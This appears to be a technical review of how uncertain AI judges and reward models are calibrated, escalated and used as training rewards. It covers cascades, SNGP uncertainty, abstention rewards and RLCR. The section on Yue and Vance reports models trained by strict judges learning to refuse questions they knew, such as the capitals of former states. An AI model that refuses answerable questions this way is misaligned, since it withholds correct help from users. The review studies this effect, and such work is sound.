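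Style can also make confidence misleading. Li and colleagues tested JEV on pairs where one answer was written more elaborately. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, JEV was wrong on 1.5% when the elaborate answer was better and 7.9% when it was worse. A chatbot that learns to write more elaborately could therefore raise the error rate among accepted verdicts without changing how many JEV escalates.

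The most serious failure came on prose that judges had to check for false claims without any reference text. On 200 chatbot responses, half of which people had labelled as containing false claims, the results were close to a coin toss:

| Judge | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 53.5% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.0% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 0.96 |

JEV's AUROC was 0.498, so its confidence did not separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Escalating to GPT-5.4 would hardly help, since it was almost as inaccurate and even more confident. All three judges were right about 69% to 70% of the time on summaries they could compare with a source document.

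Faulty labels may explain some of the poor results. Among short answers from the same dataset, JEV and GPT-6 both apparently misjudged 26, but a human reviewer found that the evidence did not support the label for 24 of them. Even so, an average confidence of 0.91 to 0.96 is unjustified if people's labels are this hard to predict.

If the developer calibrated on the same kind of prose, accuracy would be near 50% at every level of confidence. Probably no cutoff would pass the binomial test at a 10% limit, so the cascade would abstain on everything. But if the developer had calibrated on ordinary chat replies and kept a cutoff of 0.9, the cascade would accept many of these verdicts.

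### Confident errors that judges share

A cascade never escalates a confident error, so the stronger judge has no chance to correct it, though that judge would often have been wrong too. JEV gave a confidence of 1 to 2,332 of Li and colleagues' items and was right on 97.8% of them. JEV and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong on all but two of these items, so sending them to GPT-6 would have cost a lot and barely changed accuracy.

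In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) took the 84 most confident of JEV's verdicts that contradicted the human label and gave the same items to three inexpensive language models. The models repeated JEV's answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if their errors had been unrelated to JEV's. More expensive models from the same companies repeated nearly as many.

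Some of these errors may be defensible verdicts. Of the 72 errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed, so the "wrong" answer was often one that some raters had chosen.

The overlap limits how much accuracy a cascade can add. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated cascades on nine sets of human-graded material. Even when they chose each cutoff with knowledge of the right answers, starting with JEV and escalating to one of the inexpensive models improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. The cascades were better at saving money, and on seven of the nine sets, one matched the best language model for less than half the cost.

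The binomial test counts errors that all the AI judges share if the calibration labels come from people. If 8% of the accepted verdicts are confident errors that every judge makes, they count as disagreements with the human labels and take up most of a 10% limit. If the labels come from another AI judge that makes the same errors, the test counts those verdicts as agreements, so the guarantee still holds but the errors go unnoticed.

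### When low confidence justifies escalation

Jitkrittum and colleagues showed in 2023 that low confidence is a sufficient reason to escalate when the stronger judge is equally likely to be right on every item. GPT-6 did not meet this condition, since it was right on 69.6% of the items where JEV's confidence was below 0.6 and 97.8% of those where JEV's confidence was 1.

JEV's confidence was still useful because, as it rose, JEV's accuracy rose faster than GPT-6's. GPT-6 was 14.5 points more accurate on items where JEV's confidence was below 0.6, and the two were equally accurate where it was 1. With a cutoff of 0.9, GPT-6 was 7.3 points more accurate on the escalated items and 0.3 points less accurate on the accepted ones. A developer who knows only the first judge's confidence can therefore use a simple cutoff if the stronger judge's average advantage shrinks as that confidence rises.

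The fallback can also be less accurate than the first model. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a second model of JEV's kind, Perplexity's Decider, on grading essays by language learners. Its grade matched the human one 47% of the time, compared with 30% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the fallback in the simulated cascade. When the Decider was wrong, Gemini was right only 9% of the time. Sending the Decider's errors to Gemini would therefore have gained little, even if a confidence score had identified them all. The Decider's actual confidence score was barely better than chance at identifying them, with an AUROC of 0.52.

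A developer can check this before building the cascade by running both judges on the same labelled items and comparing their accuracy at each level of confidence. The comparison is more useful when made separately for each kind of task. In Li and colleagues' simulations with 96 labels, choosing separate cutoffs for RewardBench and JudgeBench reduced the chance of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 5% to 0.6%.

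## A reward model that consults a stronger judge

A cascade that escalates whenever confidence is low will also escalate cases where a better grader couldn't reduce the doubt. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, try to escalate only the cases where it could. In their system, a reward model grades most pairs of answers during reinforcement learning and sends the rest to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it gives a verdict. The reward model graded the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench in 107 seconds, while escalating every pair to DeepSeek-R1 took 1,113 seconds.

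### Why a single answer's score has no defined uncertainty

A common way to estimate a reward model's reducible uncertainty is to train several copies from different random starting points and measure how much their scores differ. This can fail when the copies learn only from comparisons. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so all of a copy's scores for a prompt can be shifted by a constant that differs from copy to copy, and even unlimited data would not determine that constant.

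Here are two copies of a reward model scoring two answers to each of two prompts:

| | Prompt 1: A | Prompt 1: B | Gap | Prompt 2: A | Prompt 2: B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Copy 2 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

On the first prompt, the copies' scores for each answer differ by 10, but every copy scores A higher by the same margin. On the second, the scores differ by only 1, but the copies rank the answers differently. Choosing prompts by the spread of single scores would therefore send the wrong one to the judge.

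The gap doesn't have this problem, because the added amount cancels. If copies give different gaps, the training data do not determine the preference. Xu and colleagues therefore train a pairwise reward model, which reads both answers together and outputs the gap directly.

Developers can also keep single scores and fix the added amount. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, does this in its ensembles with a penalty that keeps scores centered around zero. It describes this step as crucial but often overlooked. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) train on people's ratings of individual answers for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. These ratings fix the zero point but are scarcer than comparisons.

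Lou and colleagues also handle doubtful scores differently. They note that reducible and irreducible uncertainty are usually hard to tell apart, and they filter out answers whose scores have a lot of either. This keeps unreliable scores out of training without using a second judge, but the chatbot gets no feedback on those answers.

### Separating a close call from unfamiliar input

The pairwise model in Xu and colleagues' system uses a method called SNGP (spectral-normalized Gaussian process) to compute two numbers for each pair. The first, g, is the estimated gap between the answers. The second, u, measures how unlike the training data the pair is:

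u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ)

Here φ is a list of features that represents the pair inside the model, and λ is a constant, set to 10 in the experiments. The matrix Σ summarizes which combinations of features the training data covered. The researchers compute it in one extra pass through the data after training, and each training pair shrinks Σ in the direction of that pair's features. When a pair resembles many training pairs, φᵀΣφ is small and u is close to 1, while unusual pairs have a larger u. The model outputs g / u as the gap, so its estimate is also closer to a tie when the pair is unfamiliar.

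With a threshold of 1.4 on u, two pairs might be handled like this:

| | g | u | Reported gap | Chance that A is better | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar replies to a common request | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 52% | Keep |
| Two proofs unlike anything in training | 3.0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 88% | Escalate |

A rule based on confidence would instead escalate the replies and keep the proofs. Xu and colleagues argue that a close call reflects irreducible uncertainty in human preferences, so a stronger judge may not help much. A judge that generalizes better can help with unfamiliarity, which is reducible.

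A gap near zero can also come from a lack of skill, which is the weak point in this argument. A reward model might have seen thousands of algebra solutions and still be unable to find the mistake in one. Its u would be low and its g close to 0, so the system would keep the pair, although a judge that checked each step could settle it.

### Turning the judge's verdict into a reward

Reinforcement learning can work without single scores. Xu and colleagues use a method called RLOO, which generates K answers to each prompt and reinforces an answer according to how much better it is than the others. This quantity, the advantage, is an average of gaps:

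advantage of answer i = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ (rᵢ − rⱼ), summed over the other answers j

The reward model supplies the gap for the pairs it keeps, and DeepSeek-R1's verdict determines it for the rest. The judge can prefer either answer or declare a tie, but its instructions allow a tie "only if you really cannot tell their difference". A win becomes a probability of 1 − ε, where ε is a small number, a loss becomes ε, and a tie becomes exactly 0.5. The system then converts each probability to a gap by taking the logarithm of its odds. A tie therefore conveys the judge's doubt as a gap of 0, which adds nothing to either answer's advantage.

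In principle, a win from the judge is nearly certain, but in the training runs the researchers set its gap to 2, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.88. For example, with four answers, if the judge prefers A to B and the reward model puts A ahead of C by 0.8 and ahead of D by 0.2, a gap of 2 gives A an advantage of (2 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3 = 1.0. With a probability of 0.999, the gap would be 6.9 and the advantage 2.6, so the judge's verdict would count for far more than the other two comparisons combined.

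This conversion still discards some of the judge's uncertainty. A judge that is 60% sure that A is better and one that is 99% sure both produce a gap of 2, although 60% corresponds to a gap of 0.41. A tie also erases any preference the reward model had. Xu and colleagues interpret ties as irreducible uncertainty, but a judge may also declare a tie because it lacks the knowledge to compare the two answers.

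### Accuracy on the benchmarks

Xu and colleagues trained the reward model from Llama 3.1 8B on 6,766 human comparisons. Adding the uncertainty estimate changed its overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. They then escalated the pairs with the highest u and compared the results with those from escalating the same number of pairs at random. RM-Bench is the harder test because it includes pairs in which the worse answer has the more appealing style.

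| Benchmark | Pairs escalated | Accuracy, highest u | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, escalating the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs achieved 86% of the improvement from escalating all of them, compared with 36% for random escalation. On RM-Bench, escalating the most uncertain 44.1% achieved 69%, compared with 45% for random escalation.

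The judge took longer on the unfamiliar pairs, so comparing methods by number of judge calls slightly overstates the advantage of escalating by uncertainty. It still did better than random escalation for the same running time. On RewardBench, escalating by uncertainty reached 90.6% in 540 seconds, and random escalation reached 89.1% in 541.

Most of the improvement on RM-Bench came from subjects where a judge can check the answer by reasoning. At the highest escalation rate, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 83.5% on mathematics and from 54.2% to 78.3% on code, but only from 67.1% to 73.2% on chat. On RewardBench's safety questions, escalating at random gave higher accuracy than escalating by unfamiliarity, at 91.6% against 90.0%.

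### Effect on the trained chatbot

Xu and colleagues then used the system to train a chatbot on 19,456 prompts, with four answers, or six pairs, per prompt. The table shows the runs with the most escalation. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval scores are the percentage of cases in which an AI judge prefers the chatbot's answer to a reference model's, and the AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

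| Feedback in training | Pairs escalated | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | n/a | 24.5% | 22.31% | 7.47 |
| Reward model alone | 0% | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| Judge on pairs with the highest u | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| Judge on random pairs | 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

The judge added 1.7 points on Arena-Hard, less than half of what training with the reward model alone had added. The confidence intervals on these win rates are about two points either way, so both this gain and the 1.3-point lead over random escalation could be due to chance. But escalating by uncertainty beat random escalation on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval at all three escalation rates tested, which is modest evidence that the effect is real.

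The gain may have been small partly because the training prompts were general instructions, while the judge had improved accuracy most on mathematics and code. A developer who trains a chatbot on technical questions might see more benefit, but would also have to send more pairs to the judge if the questions were unfamiliar to the reward model.

### Escalating close calls instead

The main experiments compare unfamiliarity only with random choice, so they don't show that it is better than escalating close calls. The reward model in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies on closeness. It first gives a one-word verdict, A or B, then reasons at length if the probabilities of A and B are close and too much probability has gone to irrelevant words.

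An 8-billion-parameter model gave quick verdicts on 14,632 pairs, and reasoning could correct 1,523 of its errors. The rule escalated 95.8% of these correctable errors. It also escalated about 61% of all pairs, so random escalation at the same rate would have caught only about 61% of the correctable errors. Many doubtful verdicts were therefore errors that more reasoning could fix, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the uncertainty in close calls is mostly irreducible.

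This model scored 87.9% on RM-Bench, compared with 81.9% for Xu and colleagues' system. But Wu and colleagues started from a newer base model, Qwen3 8B, and trained it to reason, so the comparison does not show which escalation signal is better. Reasoning also introduced errors on 860 pairs where the quick verdict had been right, which is a reason not to escalate everything even when speed doesn't matter.

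Disagreement between repeated samples is another possible signal. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, sample several quick answers from a reward model and have it reason at length only if fewer than 80% of them agree. About 58% of their benchmark items needed no long reasoning. This signal mixes the two kinds of doubt, and it misses any mistake the model makes every time, which was common in the exam-grading experiments.

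### Where a better grader helps most

All these rules look for verdicts that are likely to be wrong, but some errors cost more than others. In an appendix to the best-of-four selection experiment, Landesberg splits the expected gain from consulting a better grader into two factors:

expected gain = probability that the judge is wrong × average loss when it is wrong

Suppose a judge has a 50% chance of picking the worse of two answers to a prompt, but the answers differ in quality by only 0.02. Having a perfect grader review that prompt would gain 0.01 on average. If the judge has a 20% chance of error on a second prompt, where the answers differ in quality by 0.2, review would gain 0.04. The second prompt is the better one to review, even though the judge is more likely to be right about it.

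Landesberg tested several ways to choose the 25% of prompts on which a better grader would replace the judge's choice. The margin is the difference between the judge's two highest scores. For the interval, the judge gave each answer a score and a range that should contain the true score 95% of the time. These are the results on 500 prompts:

| Prompts sent to the better grader | Average quality of chosen answers | Share of possible gain over random |
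|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.798 | 0% |
| Smallest margin | 0.800 | 5% |
| Widest interval | 0.808 | 26% |
| Best possible choice | 0.836 | 100% |

The margin was nearly useless because it was zero on 99% of prompts. Across all 5,000 prompts, the judge was right slightly more often when the margin was larger, but its errors on those prompts also tended to be worse, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

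Interval width and the spread of five repeated scores each had a correlation of 0.26 with the gain. The intervals were badly calibrated, containing the reference score only 74% of the time, but their width still helped rank the prompts. The spread worked because prompts with more spread had much more serious errors, though slightly fewer of them. On a set of mathematics problems, the correlation for interval width fell to 0.13, so a developer should check either signal on the task before paying for it.

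This result is evidence against escalating when the margin between coarse scores is small. Closeness could still be a useful signal for a reward model, whose scores are continuous and rarely tie, but the two-factor formula applies there too. Benchmark accuracy counts every wrong pair equally, whereas in reinforcement learning a badly wrong gap distorts the chatbot's training more than a slightly wrong one. If many of the errors that Xu and colleagues corrected were small, that could also help explain why a large improvement in accuracy had little effect on the trained chatbot.

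### Choosing which items need expert labels

The same problem arises when the better grader is a group of human experts. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, divides a judge's uncertainty into disagreement among the experts and uncertainty about how the experts would split. More labels can reduce only the second.

The judge first predicts the split. A statistical model treats this prediction as if it were a certain number of labels, λ, and adds the n real labels already collected for the item. If m is the combined estimate of the split, the expected reduction in squared error from one more label is

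(1 − Σ mⱼ²) / (λ + n + 1)²

The top of the fraction is large when the experts seem divided, and the bottom grows with the evidence. With λ = 5, three items with two possible labels would compare like this:

| Estimated split | Real labels so far | Total uncertainty (entropy) | Value of one more label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.0139 |
| 80% / 20% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0089 |
| 50% / 50% | 10 | 0.69 | 0.0020 |

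An expert's time is better spent on the second item than on the third. The third already has ten labels, which make it fairly clear that the experts are divided, so an eleventh would add little. Ranking by total uncertainty would instead tie the third item with the first and place both above the second.

Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice whose true probabilities were known. A GPT-5.6 judge read a description of each die and predicted how it would fall. The method's estimate of the judge's lack of knowledge correlated at 0.66 with the judge's actual error and only 0.08 with the true randomness of the die. The judge's stated confidence was misleading, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information and 15 when the description was so informative that its predictions were almost exactly right.

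The second test used ChaosNLI, a collection of 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Each rule chose 10% of the pairs for more labels, and the score is the total error removed from the estimated splits:

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Judge's estimated lack of knowledge | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

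Lail agrees with Xu and colleagues that a grader should escalate cases where it lacks knowledge rather than cases where people disagree. The evidence for the method is weaker than the first row suggests. The comparison planned in advance used the formula above instead of the measure in the first row, and the formula's lead over total uncertainty was inconclusive. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well as the best version of the method.

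The statistical model can lower λ on unfamiliar items, which plays the same role as u in the reward model. The tie arose because, on ChaosNLI, the model gave nearly every prediction the same weight, about five labels, so the ranking depended mostly on how many labels each pair already had. The test therefore supports counting labels but provides little evidence about whether unfamiliarity is a good signal. Settling this would require a dataset whose items vary in how familiar they are to the judge and each have many human labels, and Lail knows of no public one. Until one exists, a developer with a partly labelled dataset can start with the items that have the fewest labels, which requires no model.

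## Yes-or-no rewards from an uncertain judge

A model in training can also report doubt, if its developer lets it answer "I don't know". Whether it learns to do so depends on the reward for that answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most grading discourages it. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, so guessing is better than abstaining however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

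### Making "I don't know" worth saying

One remedy is partial credit. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. An answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, so the model should answer only when p is above 0.5.

Kalai and colleagues prefer to penalize errors and to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t). Answering then earns, on average,

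p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. A target of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9, and a target of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3. (The paper gives 2 for the second case, but that is the penalty for a target of two thirds.) This is Chow's rule again, applied by the model that answers instead of the one that grades.

Telling a model the rule does not make the model follow it. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that wrong answers would lose them up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of questions wrong. Those models are now old, but training may not fix the problem either. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which models' decisions did not depend on the target even after reinforcement learning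 with the target in the prompt.

### Turning a judge's probability into a verdict

These break-even rules assume that the grader knows which answers are right. An AI judge without a reference answer has only an estimate, and the model in training earns its reward when the judge accepts the answer, right or wrong. If the judge rejects a share r of right answers and accepts a share w of wrong ones, it accepts an answer with probability

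p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w.

With a credit of 0.5 for abstaining, the model should answer when this exceeds 0.5.

Yue and Vance (2026) studied the consequences in 814 training runs in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Each run used 750 training questions. In the runs with an AI judge, the judge estimated the probability that the answer was correct, and a cutoff turned that estimate into accept or reject.

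The table shows Llama's results on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. The break-even column applies the formula above, assuming the judge's errors are spread evenly across questions.

| Cutoff | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Break-even p | "I don't know" on new questions | Wrong answers on new questions |
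|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13% | 49% | 0.03 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.80 | 26% | 18% | 0.57 | 26% | 6% |
| 0.94 | 42% | 6% | 0.85 | 48% | 2% |
| 0.98 | 56% | 2% | None | 61% | Under 1% |

At the default cutoff of 0.50, the judge accepted so many wrong answers that almost any guess was worth making, and Llama learned to answer everything. Asking the judge to say yes only when it was certain barely helped, lowering the share of Llama's answers it accepted from 80% to 76%. Yue and Vance therefore raised the cutoff.

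If the judge's errors had been spread evenly across answers, even an answer certain to be right would have had only a 44% chance of acceptance at 0.98, and Llama should have stopped answering. It still answered 39% of new questions because the judge accepted some kinds of answer nearly every time and rejected others nearly every time, and Llama learned which kinds the judge accepted.

### How Llama lost the capitals of former states

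The judge doubted some answers, including those naming the capitals of former states such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. Yue and Vance wrote 270 questions about such capitals and 65 about the capitals of present-day countries, and used none of them in training. Before training, Llama could correctly answer 187 of the questions about former states and all 65 about present-day countries. After training with the strictest cutoff, it refused to answer 98% of those 187 questions and 1% of the 65.

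The judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but the cutoff was 0.98, so the answer earned no reward. Llama could still name most of the capitals it had declined to give. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused.

Strictness alone accounts for part of the loss. Llama lost 54% of the former capitals with an answer key that rejected right answers at random, often enough to make it abstain as often as it did with the judge. But at the cutoff of 0.80, Llama refused 42% of them with the judge and only 5% with random rejections. The figure with the judge ranged from 10% to 68% across runs.

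To find the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of its rejections. They set the verdicts by hand for twelve training questions about former-state capitals, all of which Llama answered correctly. With the other rejections copied from the 0.80 cutoff, Llama refused 5% of questions about unseen former capitals when the list accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them. The three runs ranged from 0% to 13% in the first condition and from 79% to 100% in the second, so the effect is much larger than the variation between runs. In a stricter version based on another judge, rejecting only four of the twelve raised refusals from 31% to 85%.

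The trained models separated the two groups of questions more sharply than their judges did. OLMo, another of the judges, would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day capitals. The Llama models trained with OLMo as the judge refused 89% of the former-state questions and 5% of the present-day ones. Training with other strict judges also made Llama refuse most of the former-state questions for which its own judge would have accepted the answer.

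The judges' errors on single answers had much less effect on new questions. When the judge rewarded a wrong answer, the effect was mostly limited to that question, with about 9% carrying over to others. Yue and Vance attribute this to the judge being absent when a new question arrives, so the model can use only its own confidence and what it has learned about that kind of question.

The pattern extended beyond former capitals. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", Llama models trained with the strict judges refused to answer 83% of those that Llama had answered confidently and correctly. Models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and models trained with the answer key refused 3%.

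### Why the totals looked normal

The loss barely showed in overall accuracy because the category was small. The 750 regular PopQA test questions included only 11 former-state capitals that Llama knew, so refusing all of them would lower accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. In the experiment with hand-set verdicts, the models that lost the category scored 71.4 out of 100 on the training reward, compared with 74.1 for those that kept it.

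The abstention rate was even less informative. The models that lost the category said "I don't know" to 6% of the test questions, and those that kept it to 8%. Strict judges changed where models abstained without making them abstain more. Across three datasets, models trained by strict judges withheld answers they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often. Fewer refusals elsewhere offset the extra refusals in doubted categories.

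A developer can find such a category by breaking refusals down by type of question. Yue and Vance also suggest a check that needs no labels. Before training, the developer collects the answers that the untrained model gives almost every time and counts how many the judge rejects in each category. Their judges rejected 75% of such answers about former states, compared with 46% of all such answers from Llama.

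### Five judges, a stronger judge and no judge

A majority vote of five judges did not stop Llama from refusing questions about capitals. The panel separated Llama's right answers from its wrong ones better than any single judge did, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.82 to 0.87. But the judges tended to reject the same right answers. On PopQA, when one of the four main judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. At the strict setting, the panel therefore rejected ten of the twelve training capitals, and Llama refused 95% of the unseen ones. Shared errors also weakened the panel that Hossain and colleagues studied, but here they were concentrated in one subject.

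A stronger judge solved the problem. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded without a reference answer at its default threshold, neither model lost any of the capitals in six runs. The loss came from small judges, which rejected enough wrong answers only with a strict cutoff.

Removing the judge also worked fairly well. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they rewarded that answer, and otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". Averaged over two models and three datasets, this scored 0.2 points below training with the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. On former capitals, Llama refused 11% of the questions it had known the answers to, and Qwen refused 9%.

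The method fails when a model agrees with itself on wrong answers. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, Qwen's answers were right half the time only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed. A cutoff of 20 rewarded many wrong answers, and the model finished 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Raising the cutoff to 27 fixed this, but a developer needs labelled questions to find the right cutoff, and a hundred of them gave only a rough estimate.

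A better-informed grader still led to higher scores. Models trained with Sonnet as the grader scored 2.0 points above those trained on their own votes, and a judge that could see the reference answer added 3.1 points.

### Paying the judge's probability instead

The obvious alternative to a cutoff is to use the judge's probability as the reward, so "Rome" would get 0.96. None of the runs listed in the paper's appendices did this.

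The published error rates do show what the cutoffs discarded. About 83% of Llama's sampled answers to the PopQA training questions were right. Combining that figure with the rejection and acceptance rates at each cutoff gives the approximate accuracy of the answers in between:

| Judge's probability | Share of Llama's answers | Share of these that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 20% | 55% |
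| 0.50 to 0.80 | 16% | 67% |
| 0.80 to 0.94 | 15% | 87% |
| 0.94 to 0.98 | 12% | 94% |
| Above 0.98 | 37% | 99% |

With a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, answering was better than abstaining in every one of these groups. The strictest cutoff gave zero reward to the fourth group, where the judge's probability was close to the true accuracy. Using that probability as the reward would have given Llama much more for these answers than for "I don't know".

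Raw probabilities would probably fail in the opposite direction for a weaker model. Only about half of the Qwen answers that the judge rated between 0.50 and 0.88 were right, yet each would have received a higher reward than abstaining. A recalibrated probability would give such an answer a reward of about 0.5, leaving the model indifferent between answering and abstaining, as it should be, but no run tested this.

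In the closest experiment, Yue and Vance kept the default cutoff and raised the credit for "I don't know" to 0.85. Llama then refused only 1% of the former-capital questions, but it got 26% of new questions wrong, compared with 16% when the rewards came from the answer key. Qwen got 33% of new questions wrong, compared with 16% with the answer key. Each result comes from one or two runs.

For most runs, Yue and Vance trained with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If half the answers in a group earn 0.96 and half earn 0.98, the division makes that trivial difference count as much as a difference between 0 and 1. A developer who uses probabilities as rewards would have to drop the division to preserve the size of the differences between them, as Yue and Vance did for the runs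 with a higher credit.

### Small models and short answers

The evidence covers models with at most 8 billion parameters, questions answerable in a few words, and two to six runs per condition. The pattern was weaker in smaller models. Both lost categories came from PopQA, and the researchers wrote the questions about capitals after noticing the judges' uncertainty in the training data.

Yue and Vance did not test the effect on open-ended answers. They scored two untrained models' replies to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests to see whether judges would reject harmless replies more often in some categories. The rejections did not concentrate in any category, so there was no blind spot for training to pass on, and Yue and Vance trained no model. The effect could be larger or smaller for essays and other open-ended answers, because these can be partly right, which a yes-or-no verdict cannot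 express.

### Scoring the model's own confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, leave the yes-or-no grader in place and have the trained model report the doubt. Their method, RLCR, makes the model give an answer and a confidence, q. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

The second term is the Brier score. A right answer gets a reward of 0.99 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.84 at 0.6. A wrong answer gets −0.81 at 0.9 and −0.36 at 0.6, so overstating confidence can sharply lower the reward.

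One might worry that the model would give answers it knows to be wrong, with a confidence of 0, to avoid the penalty. It has no reason to. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score, another standard way to reward honest probabilities, doesn't have this property. With that score in place of the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0.

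Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training with right-or-wrong rewards, and with a second model trained to predict when the ordinarily trained model is right. The last three columns are averages over six datasets not used in training.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other data | Calibration error, other data | AUROC, other data |
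|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was useless for finding errors. RLCR made it informative with almost no loss of accuracy, and cut the calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10. The benefit carried over to new material, although the calibration error there was still large, at 0.21.

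The grader in the HotpotQA experiment compared answers with a reference, so it made few of the errors that an AI judge makes. If a judge rejected eleven of twelve right answers about former states, RLCR would train the model to state a confidence of about 0.08 for them, because it trains the confidence to predict the judge's verdict. That low confidence would be as wrong as a refusal. But the model would presumably still name Rome, and a developer with a few labelled examples could notice the error and correct the confidence after training.

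### How sharply abstention depends on the penalty

Rewarding a model more for abstaining than for answering wrongly can produce very different models depending on the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on grade-school mathematics, with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and minus a penalty for a wrong answer. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering and abstaining should give the same average reward at a penalty of 0.701 / 0.299, or 2.34. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of problems.

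| Penalty | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

Somewhere between penalties of 2.9 and 9.4, the model switched from answering nearly everything to answering nearly nothing. At the highest penalty, it refused every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. A model that judged each problem separately would have kept answering those.

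With a penalty of 2.9, the model kept answering because its accuracy improved. Answering lost points at first, but within 40 steps its accuracy on the problems it answered had passed the 75% needed to gain points. With a penalty of 9.4, its accuracy reached at most 80%, and it stopped answering before it could improve further. The right penalty therefore depends on how accurate the model will become, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

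On other tasks, behavior changes more gradually as the penalty rises. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention to 34%. On logic puzzles, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300, so a developer who stopped at step 80 would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was too high. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything.

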